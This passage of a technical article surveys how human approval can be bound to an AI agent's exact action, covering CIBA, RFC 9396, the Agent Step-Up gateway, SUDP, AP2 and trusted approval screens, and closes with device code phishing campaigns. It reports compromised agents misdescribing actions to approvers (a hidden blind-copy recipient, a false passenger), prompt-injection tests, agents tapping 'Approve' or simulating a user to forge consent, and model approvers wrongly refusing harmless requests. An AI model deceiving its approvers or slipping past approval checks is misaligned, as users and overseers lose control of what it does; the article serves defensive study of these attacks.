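If the travel program had also printed "NW-7K2P" in its chat window, the user could open the laptop and compare. A match would help someone running several agents tell which one sent the request, but it wouldn't show which flight the agent wants to buy.

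Members of the OpenID Foundation suggested stronger kinds of matching in *CIBA Binding Messages*, an entry in their issue tracker. One suggestion was to bind the two devices to each other for a short time. Another was to pass the code by NFC or a scanned bar code, so that nobody has to compare it by eye. The person who opened the issue put it on hold because the change didn't seem to belong in the existing CIBA document. Either idea would help a shopper at a till, but an absent user isn't near the other device to tap or scan it.

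### A description does not limit the token

A developer can instead use the binding message to describe the purchase, as Auth0's quickstart does. This is better for an absent user, who can now refuse if EUR 412.00 is too much.

But the description and the order are separate pieces of data. The client sends the description to the authorization server, which shows it to the user and then issues a token with the scope `flights:buy`. CIBA has no field that carries the description on to Northwind, so Northwind can't compare it with the order. If a bug makes the client describe one flight and order another, every check succeeds and the user gets the wrong ticket.

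The quickstart's code fills the text from the tool call's arguments, which makes such a mistake less likely but doesn't stop the client from sending a different order later.

### Authorization details for EUR 412.00

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, defined a way to send the same information as structured data. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which a client can use wherever it could use a scope, including in a CIBA request. For the Northwind ticket, with invented values, it might contain:

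```
[
  {
    "type": "https://booking.example/flight_purchase",
    "locations": ["https://booking.example/orders"],
    "actions": ["buy"],
    "flight": "NW118",
    "date": "2027-01-14",
    "passenger": "A. Meyer",
    "seats": 1,
    "price": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "412.00" }
  }
]
```

Only `type` is required in every object, and it determines which other fields the object may contain. The standard defines a few common fields, such as `locations` and `actions`, and Northwind would define the rest.

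An approval covers every combination of the values listed in the common fields. If `actions` contained both "buy" and "cancel" and `locations` contained two addresses, the client could take either action at either address. For a single purchase, each list should therefore have one entry.

The authorization server must reject an object with an unknown type, an unknown field, a missing required field or an invalid value. Auth0 checks only the type, so a request without a price could reach the user's phone.

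The user's decision can also change the details. For example, the server might let the user choose a payment card at 07:30 and add that choice to the object. The server returns the approved version with the token, and the client should read that version before ordering anything.

### Why the service has to check the details

Like the "make purchases" scope in the earlier example, a bearer token with the scope `flights:buy` lets the client order at EUR 4,120.00 as easily as at EUR 412.00.

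Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call this "reusable authority", meaning the ability to cause more than one operation. They point out that tying a token to the client's key does not solve the problem. The key stops a thief from using the token, but the client can still choose what to order.

Authorization details remove most of this freedom if both servers do their part. The authorization server must make the approved details available to Northwind. It can put them inside a signed token, or supply them when Northwind asks about a token, which OAuth calls introspection. Northwind then has to compare them with the order:

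| Order the client sends | Token with the scope only | Token with details that Northwind checks |
|---|---|---|
| NW118, 14 January, EUR 412.00 | accepts | accepts |
| NW118, 14 January, EUR 4,120.00 | accepts | refuses |
| NW118, 15 January, EUR 412.00 | accepts | refuses |
| the approved order, sent a second time | accepts | accepts, unless Northwind records which tokens it has honoured |

The comparison also gives the client a reason to describe the purchase correctly, because a false price in the checked details ends up in the token and makes the real order fail. A client that misstates the price in free text can still place its order.

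Northwind has to write the comparison itself because the fields mean different things in different services. Lodderstedt and colleagues rule out any normalization when comparing text, so "412.0" and "412.00" count as different. If a client formatted the price inconsistently, Northwind would refuse a correct order, which is inconvenient but safe.

The problem in the last row of the table needs a separate remedy, since the standard doesn't limit a token to one order. The standard's example token contains a transaction number for tracing a payment between systems. Northwind could use a similar number to refuse a second order.

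A developer can also undo the protection by requesting the `flights:buy` scope alongside the details. The standard treats the scope and the details as independent permissions, so Northwind might accept an order on the scope alone. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of them. The travel program should therefore send the details with `openid` as its only scope.

RFC 9396 has no standard way for a service to publish the format it expects, which is a practical obstacle for an agent that deals with many airlines. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. Its January version also lets a service reject a call and return the details that the client needs to request. Northwind could then write the flight and the price itself, which would be better than relying on the agent's account.

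Even with perfect checks, this method leaves weak evidence for a later dispute. Kodathala and colleagues note that CIBA with authorization details produces a bearer token but no signature from the user. If the user denies having approved the ticket, Northwind must rely on the authorization server's records.

### Signing a digest of the complete action

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, called Agent Step-Up, obtains a signature from the user and also controls what happens afterwards. It runs on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. For the Northwind ticket, it would work like this:

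1. The agent sends the gateway a call to the "buy flight" tool with all its arguments. It can add an explanation, which never becomes part of the signed data.
2. The gateway puts the call into canonical form, a single fixed way of writing the same data, and computes its digest.
3. The gateway's policy requires approval for this purchase, so the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only an identifier for it.
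4. The user opens the gateway's page on the phone, which displays the stored call. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a value computed from the digest.
5. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent calls again with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored in step 3.

The agent cannot substitute another order after the approval. If it resends arguments in step 6 and their digest differs, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. A second attempt with the same identifier also fails. In scripted tests, changed arguments got through every time when the approval named only the run or session, and never when it was tied to the call.

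Canonical form is necessary because computers can write the same data in several ways. These two lines describe the same purchase but have different digests:

```
{"price":"412.00","seats":1}
{"seats": 1, "price": "412.00"}
```

The gateway fixes the order of the fields and the spacing using a published scheme, RFC 8785. It also standardizes values such as email addresses and file paths, and refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. Yu and colleagues explain that this step matters as much as the hash, because if two different purchases produced the same bytes, approving one would also approve the other, however strong the hash function was.

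The passkey signs a challenge that includes more than the digest:

```
digest    = SHA-256( canonical( call ) )
challenge = SHA-256( canonical( tag, digest, identifier, nonce, grant ) )
```

The identifier and the nonce tie the signature to this one request, so nobody can reuse it to approve an identical purchase next week. The tag marks the signature as an approval. The grant field is empty for a single purchase and is used only when the user also approves similar actions in advance.

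A digest can protect only what the call contains. If the "buy flight" tool took a flight number but no price, the signature would cover the flight at any price charged when the order went through. Yu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the approved data to fully determine the action, with nothing relevant added after the approval. Northwind's tool would need to take the price as an argument and reject a sale at any other price.

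The gateway also has to be the only route to Northwind, because if the travel program kept its own token for `flights:buy`, it could order directly and skip the approval. Kodathala and colleagues therefore keep the credentials on the gateway. They also offer an alternative in which the gateway issues a short-lived token containing the digest, and the service checks the digest and accepts the token only once. Northwind would then have direct proof of what the gateway authorized, but would have to adapt its software.

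The design doesn't replace CIBA, because it still needs a way to get an absent user to open the approval page. A CIBA notification could do that.

### What the proof establishes

Kodathala and colleagues proved the main properties of their design with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols for any number of sessions. In their model the agent is entirely hostile. It chooses every call, sees every reply from the gateway and can send the gateway any message. The results depend on three assumptions:

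- **The user decides from the trusted part of the screen**, where the gateway shows the call, and ignores the agent's explanation.
- **Only the user can register the first passkey** for the user's account.
- **The approval page is honest**, so it shows the same call that it asks the passkey to sign.

| What Tamarin proved | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| If an action runs, the user approved that action beforehand | all three |
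| If an action runs, the user's passkey signed its digest | passkey registration |
| Each approval runs at most one action | none |
| Anyone with the public key can check exactly what the passkey signed | passkey registration |
| A valid receipt shows that the user approved the action | all three |

The difference between the first two rows matters in a dispute. If the user ignored the displayed call and believed the agent's false explanation, the passkey still signed the digest of the real purchase, so the receipt would be genuine even though the user had misunderstood.

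Kodathala and colleagues then removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found a way to break the design every time. They also tested weaker designs. When an approval named only the agent's run or session, both results about which action runs failed. When the design left out the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use result failed. All 53 statements they checked came out as expected, including the ones they expected to fail.

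The proof covers a model of the protocol, so the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it could still contain a mistake that the model doesn't. No proof can show that a tired person at 07:30 will read the screen, so the first assumption is the hardest to rely on. The paper's experiments on approval screens and separate devices deal with that problem.

### What agent software does by default

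Many developers rely on the approval step built into the framework that runs their agent. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of these frameworks. They tested nine using a stand-in for the AI model, so that a model's behaviour couldn't affect the results, and reviewed the code of the tenth.

In the eight cases where binding could be measured, it held in three, held partly in one and failed in four. To pass, a runtime had to prevent both the software that resumes a paused run and anything able to edit the saved data from changing an approved action. Changes made by the approver didn't count against it, because the approver may have good reason to correct an argument.

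Approvals were also not reliably limited to one use. In five of the seven cases where this could be measured, the runtime could repeat an approved action after returning to an earlier saved state. This could matter for an agent that waits overnight. If the travel program's server crashed just after the purchase and then restored its 07:29 state, the program might buy a second ticket.

According to one reading of the software's interfaces, none of the runtimes produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. Most stored the approval as an unsigned yes or no.

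These results describe the default features, and a team can add its own checks. They also leave out the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, because Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for them but didn't run the tests. Still, a developer who adds an approval step to one of the tested runtimes shouldn't assume that the approved call is the one that will run.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

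Agent Step-Up acknowledges that the idea behind it is older than the gateway. Microsoft adopted a similar design in June 2026 as ADR 0030, an architecture decision record for its Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft (2026) describes the toolkit as open-source software that enforces policy on agents while they run.

According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit described in ADR 0030 also computes a digest of the canonical action, uses each approval only once and refuses to act if a check fails. It doesn't accept a language model's output as human approval. When they changed an action after approval, the toolkit detected the different digest and stopped. They call ADR 0030 the strongest outside design they tested.

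However, the user doesn't sign the digest, and the company that installs the toolkit decides where and how to ask for approval. So ADR 0030 can establish that the action that ran was the one approved, but its records are weaker evidence that a particular person approved it.

The toolkit also departs from RFC 8785 in how it writes decimal numbers. In three of five samples, software written in another programming language would have computed a different digest. This mismatch can make the check reject a valid approval, but it never makes it accept a false one. A developer can avoid the problem by writing the price as text ("412.00") or as a whole number of cents (41,200).

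### SUDP, where the approval also unlocks the credential

Yu and colleagues' Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) is the closest to Agent Step-Up. The agent proposes an operation, the user approves it, and a "custodian" that holds the user's credentials carries it out. The user's passkey signs a hash of the operation together with a fresh random value, which the custodian accepts only once.

The two designs differ in how they protect the stored credentials. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway can use Northwind's credential at any time, so an intruder who took over the gateway could buy tickets without anyone's approval. SUDP's custodian stores the credential encrypted and can decrypt it only with a key produced by the gesture that signs the approval, so an intruder who copied the custodian's storage would get nothing usable. The credential is exposed in the custodian's memory while the purchase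 runs, and Yu and colleagues rely on secure hardware to protect it there.

Their fresh value lasts only minutes, which doesn't suit an absent user. If the custodian issued it at 03:00, it would expire long before 07:30. The custodian could instead issue the value when the user opens the request.

Yu and colleagues prove their protocol's security properties on paper and report that it adds less than a millisecond to each call. Kodathala and colleagues point out that SUDP still has no machine-checked proof and has not been tested against attacks.

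### AP2, where the merchant signs first

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases. Google announced it in September 2025, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* reports that it was donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. A user can sign limits for purchases the agent will make later, or approve a single purchase once its details are final.

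AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a single purchase. For the Northwind ticket they would be:

1. Northwind signs a "checkout", a statement of what it will sell and for how much.
2. The agent prepares two "mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of Northwind's checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", which must run ordinary code and no AI model, shows the purchase to the user and obtains a signature on both mandates.
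4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. Northwind checks that the hash in the purchase mandate matches its own checkout.
6. The payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout, and takes the payment.

AP2's main advantage over the other designs is that the seller, Northwind, supplies the content the user approves. In Agent Step-Up, the user approves the agent's call, which could contain a price the agent misread. AP2 takes the price from the seller's signed offer, and the seller can't easily dispute it later. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry AP2 mandates, requires the purchase mandate to contain the merchant's full checkout, not just a summary.

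AP2's protection against a false approval depends on who provides the trusted surface. The company behind the shopping agent may build the surface into its own app. Whoever checks a mandate can then accept it because they trust that company, without a signature from the user's own credential. This might satisfy a merchant, but it protects the user less than a passkey does, because a fault in the company's app could produce an approval the user never gave.

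Kodathala and colleagues ran binding tests on AP2's sample software, which rejected every altered payment. They also cite a formal analysis that found inconsistencies in AP2 and three other payment protocols.

A single-purchase approval in AP2 requires the user to be available to see the finished checkout. The travel agent could get Northwind's signed offer at 03:00 but would have to wait until 07:30 for the user's signature.

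| | What the approval is tied to | Who signs | Who carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Step-Up | digest of the agent's call | the user's passkey | the gateway |
| ADR 0030 | digest of the action | nobody, on the user's side | the company's own agent software |
| SUDP | digest of the operation, with a fresh value | the user's passkey | the custodian |
| AP2, single purchase | hash of the merchant's signed checkout | the user, or a trusted agent company | the merchant and the payment companies |

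These designs don't share a format for their records. If the user disputes the ticket, a bank that can read AP2 mandates may not be able to read a receipt from Agent Step-Up. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft at the IETF, proposes a receipt with a human signature over one exact action. Others could check the receipt without access to the agent's systems. The IETF has not adopted the draft as a standard, so for now a company that wants usable evidence has to agree on a format with whoever will judge its disputes.

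## Does it matter who writes the approval screen and which device shows it?

A signed digest guarantees that the approved call is the one that runs, but users read the approval screen, not the digest. If the agent writes the text on that screen, a user can approve a harmless description while their passkey signs a harmful call.

Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves the copy out of its otherwise accurate description. The user would not see the extra recipient on a screen that contains only the agent's description, but a screen built from the call itself lists both recipients in its title. Similarly, an agent could describe the Northwind ticket as "one seat to the conference, EUR 412.00" while its call names a stranger as the passenger.

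People are bad at noticing when an agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed the attacks, and in some scenarios experts did worse than other participants. The study didn't test approval screens, so we can't use the figure to predict how many people would approve a false request. But it suggests that users who rely on what the agent tells them have little protection.

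### Building the screen from the action

The remedy is trusted rendering, in which code outside the agent's control builds the approval screen from the action itself. Kodathala and colleagues allow the agent's own words in only one area of the screen, labelled as untrusted. They also require that two different actions never produce the same screen. For the Northwind ticket, it might look like this:

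```
BUY 1 seat from "Northwind Air" for EUR "412.00"

Arguments (names chosen by the agent)
  arg.flight:     "NW118"        [text]
  arg.date:       "2027-01-14"   [date]
  arg.passenger:  "A. Meyer"     [text]

Agent's explanation (UNVERIFIED, may be false)
  Cheapest flight that lands before the conference opens.
```

Their gateway, Agent Step-Up, follows six rules, most of which counter a particular trick:

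- Each value has a type and quotation marks, so the text "true" can't pass for a yes/no setting.
- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path.
- Invisible characters become visible markers. In one test, the agent had hidden a command behind 3,000 blank characters.
- The agent's argument names stay in their own section with a fixed prefix, so it can't invent a field called "Verified by Northwind" and have it look official.
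- A warning appears if a command contains program code.
- The agent's explanation stays folded away until the user opens it.

Existing software breaks some of these rules. Kodathala and colleagues tested form-mode elicitation in the Model Context Protocol, where a tool's server writes the question. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. AP2's sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same on the screen. This fault doesn't affect the signed mandate.

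CIBA's binding message isn't trusted rendering if the agent can influence its text. Authorization details protect the user about as well as trusted rendering, but only for the fields that Northwind compares with the order.

### What happened when the agent lied

Kodathala and colleagues measured the difference with AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that read untrusted content. They made 609 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a malicious instruction. In each pair, the agent requested the malicious action but claimed to be carrying out the user's task. Programs acted as the approver, and no human took part.

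One program compared what the screen showed with what the task required. Another believed the agent's words whenever the screen included them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Approval screen | Approver who compares the screen with the task | Approver who believes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 54% | 54% |
| Built from the call, with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
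| Built from the call, without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |

Trusted rendering stopped all but 3% of attacks when the comparing approver reviewed the requests. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The comparing approver is a program that knew exactly what the correct screen should look like and never missed a difference, so Kodathala and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit on what any person could achieve.

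The trusted screen didn't help the approver who believed the agent until the agent's explanation was removed. Labeling the explanation "unverified" doesn't help someone who ignores the label. Without the explanation, an absent user may wonder why the agent chose this flight, but they can ask in the chat before they approve. I would leave the explanation out for a purchase.

The last row of the table is relevant to dynamic linking, which requires only that the payer see the amount and the payee. A screen that shows only those two items leaves out other changes, such as an extra recipient on an email.

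### Fifteen models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a second AI model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested this kind of approver by giving 15 language models from nine vendors 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description, a trusted screen with the agent's explanation, and a trusted screen without it.

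The models caught 30% of the malicious requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they had the trusted screen and the explanation. Every model improved. They caught none of the hidden recipients, false descriptions or padding from the description alone, but caught all of them on the trusted screen. They did catch 96% of the look-alike web addresses from the description alone, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in it.

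Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so these models behaved much more like the comparing approver than the trusting one. This is not evidence of how people would behave.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the trusted screen, compared with none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test: the messages contained text such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real content, and this text appeared on the trusted screen but not in the description. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the rate would have been about 2%. An unexplained fare code on a real screen could cause similar refusals, so developers need to present details in a form the user recognises.

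### What people did with more detail

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested human approvers. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, and each volunteer decided on six harmless requests and six unsafe ones:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
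| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Even with the exact arguments on screen, people approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. One reason is that two thirds of those requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a screen that accurately describes this one action doesn't reveal the problem.

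The Northwind purchase could go wrong in the same way. If the agent took the conference date from a forged email, the screen would correctly show a flight on 14 January, and the user might not remember that the conference is in February. The study's fourth screen addresses this by quoting the user's instructions and stating where the data came from, with links to the evidence.

The advantage of the fourth screen over the third could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Also, half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would see in practice.

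### A trusted screen on the agent's own computer

A browser can provide trusted rendering without a phone. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built it into a browser that an agent operates. In one of their attacks, a button labelled "Save draft" on a web page actually transfers 5,000 to a criminal. An ordinary confirmation would repeat the label. Their browser reads the form behind the button and displays the real recipient and amount in its own interface, which the page can't alter, with "Deny" as the default. It checks both values again as the request leaves, in case the page has changed them since the approval.

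Without this protection, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. With it, no attacks succeeded across 24 test scenarios, and the browser blocked no legitimate actions. The screen exposed these attacks, but the approver was again simulated, so the test did not measure whether a person would notice them.

The browser also warns about any amount that the user's instructions didn't mention. The user asked for "something cheap", so the EUR 412.00 Northwind ticket would trigger a nuisance warning about a purchase the user wants.

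### Why a second device made no measurable difference

Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with approval on a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The other three combinations differed because only the phone version let the user approve similar actions in advance.

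They report as a negative result that a trusted screen on the computer did as well as one on a phone. They explain that this was bound to happen because their experiments compromised the agent but never the computer's display. They still think a second device is worthwhile if an attacker might compromise the computer, or if someone else will need to verify the approval later.

### A proof about machines the agent controls

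Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, analysed the case that those experiments left out. They assume that the agent controls the user's whole computer and that the user can reach the service only through it. They prove that no protocol can then guarantee human approval. For the Northwind ticket, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent runs a simulated user on the computer, which follows the same steps that the protocol expects of the real one.
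2. The simulated user enrols with Northwind.
3. The agent requests the ticket, and the simulated user approves it.
4. Northwind receives exactly the messages that a real approval would produce, so it accepts them. The real user has seen nothing.

Any protocol that accepts an honest user's approval must therefore also accept this false one. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the agent is at the user's end of the connection. For much the same reason, approval codes sent to an inbox the agent can read don't prove that the user approved.

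The proof assumes that the user and the service share no secret at the start. They could agree on one in person at a bank branch, but Breckenridge and colleagues count the branch as a trusted party outside the agent's control, and the proof shows that such a party is necessary.

This is consistent with the null result, because a trusted screen on the computer can work as long as the agent controls only its own software, but fails once the agent controls the machine.

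### What a trusted device must add

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a separate device makes a secure protocol possible if and only if its links with the user and with the service are both protected. On the link with the user, the device must either show something that the agent can't read or receive something that the agent can't forge, such as the press of a physical button. The link with the service must meet the same condition.

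The link with the service usually depends on attestation, a signed statement that a genuine device created the key. Northwind can trace this statement back to the device's manufacturer or the maker of its operating system. Without attestation, the agent could create its own key and present it to Northwind as the key on the user's phone. Attestation can also show that nobody can copy the key out of the device. This matters if users might give the agent their key to avoid being asked, because Northwind couldn't tell the agent's approvals from theirs.

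On the user's side, a button works only together with a trustworthy screen. Pressing it proves that the user agreed to something, but the agent could have shown them a different purchase. Breckenridge and colleagues rate common devices by these requirements:

| Device | Main weakness | Secure if the user is honest | Secure if the user tries to delegate to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with its own screen and buttons | none found | yes | yes |
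| Hardware wallet with a key derived from a recovery phrase | the user can copy the key | yes | no |
| Security key without a screen | the user can't see what it signs | no | no |
| Phone app for approving push requests (Duo) | the service can't verify the key | no | no |
| App that generates six-digit codes | the code isn't tied to an action | no | no |

The push app is the closest to a typical CIBA service. An agent that reads the activation code on the user's computer could enrol its own key in place of the user's phone. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that a service willing to trust Duo could get much stronger protection if Duo verified each phone's key and enforced strict settings. With CIBA, Northwind already trusts the authorization server, so Northwind's protection depends heavily on how carefully that server enrols phones.

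### A prototype for ordinary phones

Breckenridge and colleagues also built Countersign, an approval app for Android and iPhone that meets both requirements under certain assumptions. When the user enrols, the phone creates a key pair in its secure hardware and sends the service the public key with an attestation. For each approval, the app displays the message, the user gives a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone signs exactly the text on the screen. The core code is about 800 lines for the service and 150 for each app.

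The fingerprint or face scan matters because the agent might run on the phone too. Phone agents often use accessibility features that let them read other apps' screens and tap buttons, so an agent could press "Approve" without the user. It can't fake the scan, because the biometric sensor sends its readings directly to the secure hardware.

Countersign still relies on the phone's operating system to display the right message. A protected screen like the one in Android Protected Confirmation would remove this weakness. On Android, the service can request a new check of the phone's integrity with every approval, though the check can miss an attack made since the phone last started. Apple's attestation doesn't show whether an iPhone is jailbroken, so the service has to assume that it isn't. The prototype also has no way to recover a lost key, and Northwind would have to change its own software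 to use the prototype.

A secure phone can still display a false message. Breckenridge and colleagues don't model how requests are worded or whether people understand them. They describe an approval package from World, a digital identity project, in which the phone displays a summary written by the agent, but the resulting proof doesn't cover that summary. An agent could therefore lie about the Northwind ticket and get a genuine approval without tampering with the user's phone.

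## Why is the device code flow so easy to phish?

Device code phishing abuses OAuth's device authorization grant, also called the device code flow. An attacker tricks a person into entering a short code on a genuine sign-in page, which signs in the attacker's device. The attacker gets a genuine approval without controlling the person's agent or phone. The attack matters for agents because programs without a browser commonly use this flow to connect to a user's account.

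### Signing in with a code

*OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019), published as RFC 8628, defines the flow for smart televisions, printers and other devices that have no suitable browser or no practical way to type. The pattern was already in wide use, according to self-issued, a co-author's blog.

Suppose the travel program runs on a remote server that the user reaches through a text terminal. To connect it to an account, they would go through these steps:

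1. The program sends its client identifier to the authorization server, usually with the scope it wants.
2. The server returns a web address and two codes. The program keeps the long one, the device code, to itself. The short one, the user code, might be "WDJB-MJHT".
3. The program displays the address and the user code.
4. The user opens the address in a browser on a phone or laptop, logs in, enters the code, and approves or declines the request.
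5. Meanwhile, the program polls the server with the device code, much as a CIBA client does.
6. If the user has approved, the server returns an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.

The program only has to make outgoing connections and display a line of text. The user's browser doesn't have to send anything back to the program, so the flow works where a redirect would fail.

Today people mainly encounter the flow in command-line tools, according to Push Security, a company that sells browser security software. The tools for Azure, GitHub and AWS all use it or have used it. A coding agent in a cloud container often runs the same tools and, like a developer on a remote machine, has to sign in through a browser that is somewhere else. GitHub's command-line tool uses device codes by default, so an agent that needs GitHub may well print a code and ask its user to enter it.

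The device code flow usually gives the agent ongoing access to an account, not approval for one purchase. The time limit, 1,800 seconds in the standard's example, is also too short for a sleeping user, as it is with many CIBA services. Denniss and colleagues recommend that a client start the flow only when the user prompts it, to avoid unnecessary polling of the server.

### A request that belongs to nobody

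| | Device code flow | CIBA |
|---|---|---|
| How the server learns whose account to use | the user logs in and enters a code | the client names the user in a hint |
| How the request reaches the user | the client shows a code and an address | the server contacts the user's phone |
| Which clients can use it | any, including those that can't keep a credential secret | only clients that can |
| What links the two devices | the code | a binding message, if there is one |

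Unlike a CIBA request, a device code request doesn't name a user. The server connects it to the account of whoever enters the code. This is convenient for signing in to a television, because anyone in the household can do it, but it also lets an attacker request a code on their own device and send it to someone else.

A user can't tell from a code such as "WDJB-MJHT" whether the travel program or a criminal requested it. Push Security reports that providers typically let anyone generate a code, from any machine, without proving a connection to the target organisation. The server could show the name of the requesting application, but attackers often use the identifiers of Microsoft applications, so the victim sees a familiar name.

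A longer code wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the code. The server gave it to him. Guessing is already unlikely to work. The example code has eight letters from an alphabet of 20, which gives 20^8, or 25.6 billion, possibilities. If the server allows five guesses, the chance of hitting a particular code is about one in five billion.

The page where the victim enters the code is also genuine, even if the message that led them there was false. People who check the address bar will see the right address, and security software has no fake login form to detect at that point.

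*Device Code Phishing* (Schneier, 2025) describes the flow as two separate paths, one from the device that wants access and one from the user's browser. The protocol cannot check that both belong to the same person. Denniss and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2019 and recommended telling users that they are authorizing a device and asking them to confirm that it is in their possession. They also suggested that, when a link has already filled in the code, the server should ask the user to check that the device shows the same one.

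These measures depend on the user understanding the question. A victim who thinks the code opens a shared document may not realise that another device is involved. Comparing the codes doesn't expose the attack either, because the attacker's message contains the code the server expects.

Agents could make the deception easier. Push Security argues that routine use of device codes makes entering one feel normal. If a coding agent asks its user to enter a code every few days, an email that says "your assistant has been disconnected, enter this code" will look less odd to that user than to someone who has only used one to sign in on a television.

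### Why the second factor doesn't help, and what a passkey does

A fingerprint or one-time code from the victim shows that the real account owner is at the browser, but it shows nothing about the device waiting for the tokens. A correct second factor therefore completes the attacker's session. According to Push Security, a victim who is already logged in may not need a second factor and may only have to enter the user code and choose an account.

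Passkeys don't stop device code phishing, because the victim signs in at the real website, where the passkey works as intended. The attacker never gets the passkey, but he doesn't need it because he has the tokens. Passkeys do protect very well against phishing in which a fake website passes the victim's password and one-time code on to the real one. A passkey works only for the website it was created for, so the fake site can't obtain a usable signature.

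The signature in an ordinary passkey login covers only the website and a fresh challenge, not the device that will receive the access. In Agent Step-Up, by contrast, the passkey signature covers one exact action.

Passkeys are still worth having. *Browser threat landscape* (Green, 2026) describes an attack that automatically switched to a fake login page after the device code timed out. A passkey should stop that second attempt unless the account also accepts a weaker login method.

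### State-linked campaigns

According to Push Security, researchers first documented the technique in 2020, but nobody identified it in real attacks until August 2024.

Microsoft (2025) reported on 13 February that a group it called Storm-2372 had been using device code phishing since August 2024. Its targets included governments and defence, telecommunications, health and energy organisations in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. In many cases the attackers first posed as a prominent person on a messaging service, then sent an invitation to an online meeting with a device code as the "meeting ID". Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was aligned with Russian interests, and in July 2026 it added that Storm-2372 was part of Midnight Blizzard, a larger hacking operation. The report does not give the number of victims.

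CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, reports that the security company Volexity published its own findings on the same day. Volexity had noticed the attacks in late January, when somebody broke into a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing* reports that the attackers impersonated staff of government departments and research institutions. Volexity judged the technique more effective than most other targeted phishing. SecurityWeek reports that Volexity named three Russia-linked groups but thought one might be behind all the attacks.

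Publicity may have discouraged some of these attacks. Volexity's follow-up, *Phishing for Codes*, reported that Russian use of device codes dropped after February. From early March, suspected Russian attackers instead asked victims for authorization codes, the temporary codes that the browser redirect produces. But The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that another group, probably aligned with Russia, was using device codes against Russia specialists at think tanks.

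### How criminals took it up

In 2025, criminals used the technique in a large campaign against customers of Salesforce, a business software company. They telephoned employees and talked them through entering a code. Push Security gives totals of more than 1,000 compromised organisations and a claimed 1.5 billion stolen records, but these include later break-ins that used credentials stolen in earlier ones, so they don't show how many people entered a device code. Researchers quoted in Security Boulevard's *Surge of OAuth Device Code Phishing Attacks Targets M365 Accounts* (2025) called the technique's widespread use since September 2025 "highly unusual".

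Attackers then began selling the technique as a service. The sellers of a kit called EvilTokens first posted publicly on the messaging app Telegram on 16 February 2026, according to Huntress, a company that monitors customers' accounts for break-ins. The kit included AI tools to tailor phishing emails and to search a stolen mailbox for messages useful in payment fraud, and the sellers soon added round-the-clock customer support. Help Net Security's *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (2026) reports that the documented campaigns mainly targeted staff in finance, human resources, transport and logistics.

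Huntress saw its first case on 19 February and a sharp rise on 2 March. By 20 March the campaign had reached more than 340 organisations in five countries. The most common pretexts were construction bids and requests to view or sign a document. The messages were hard to filter because no two were identical.

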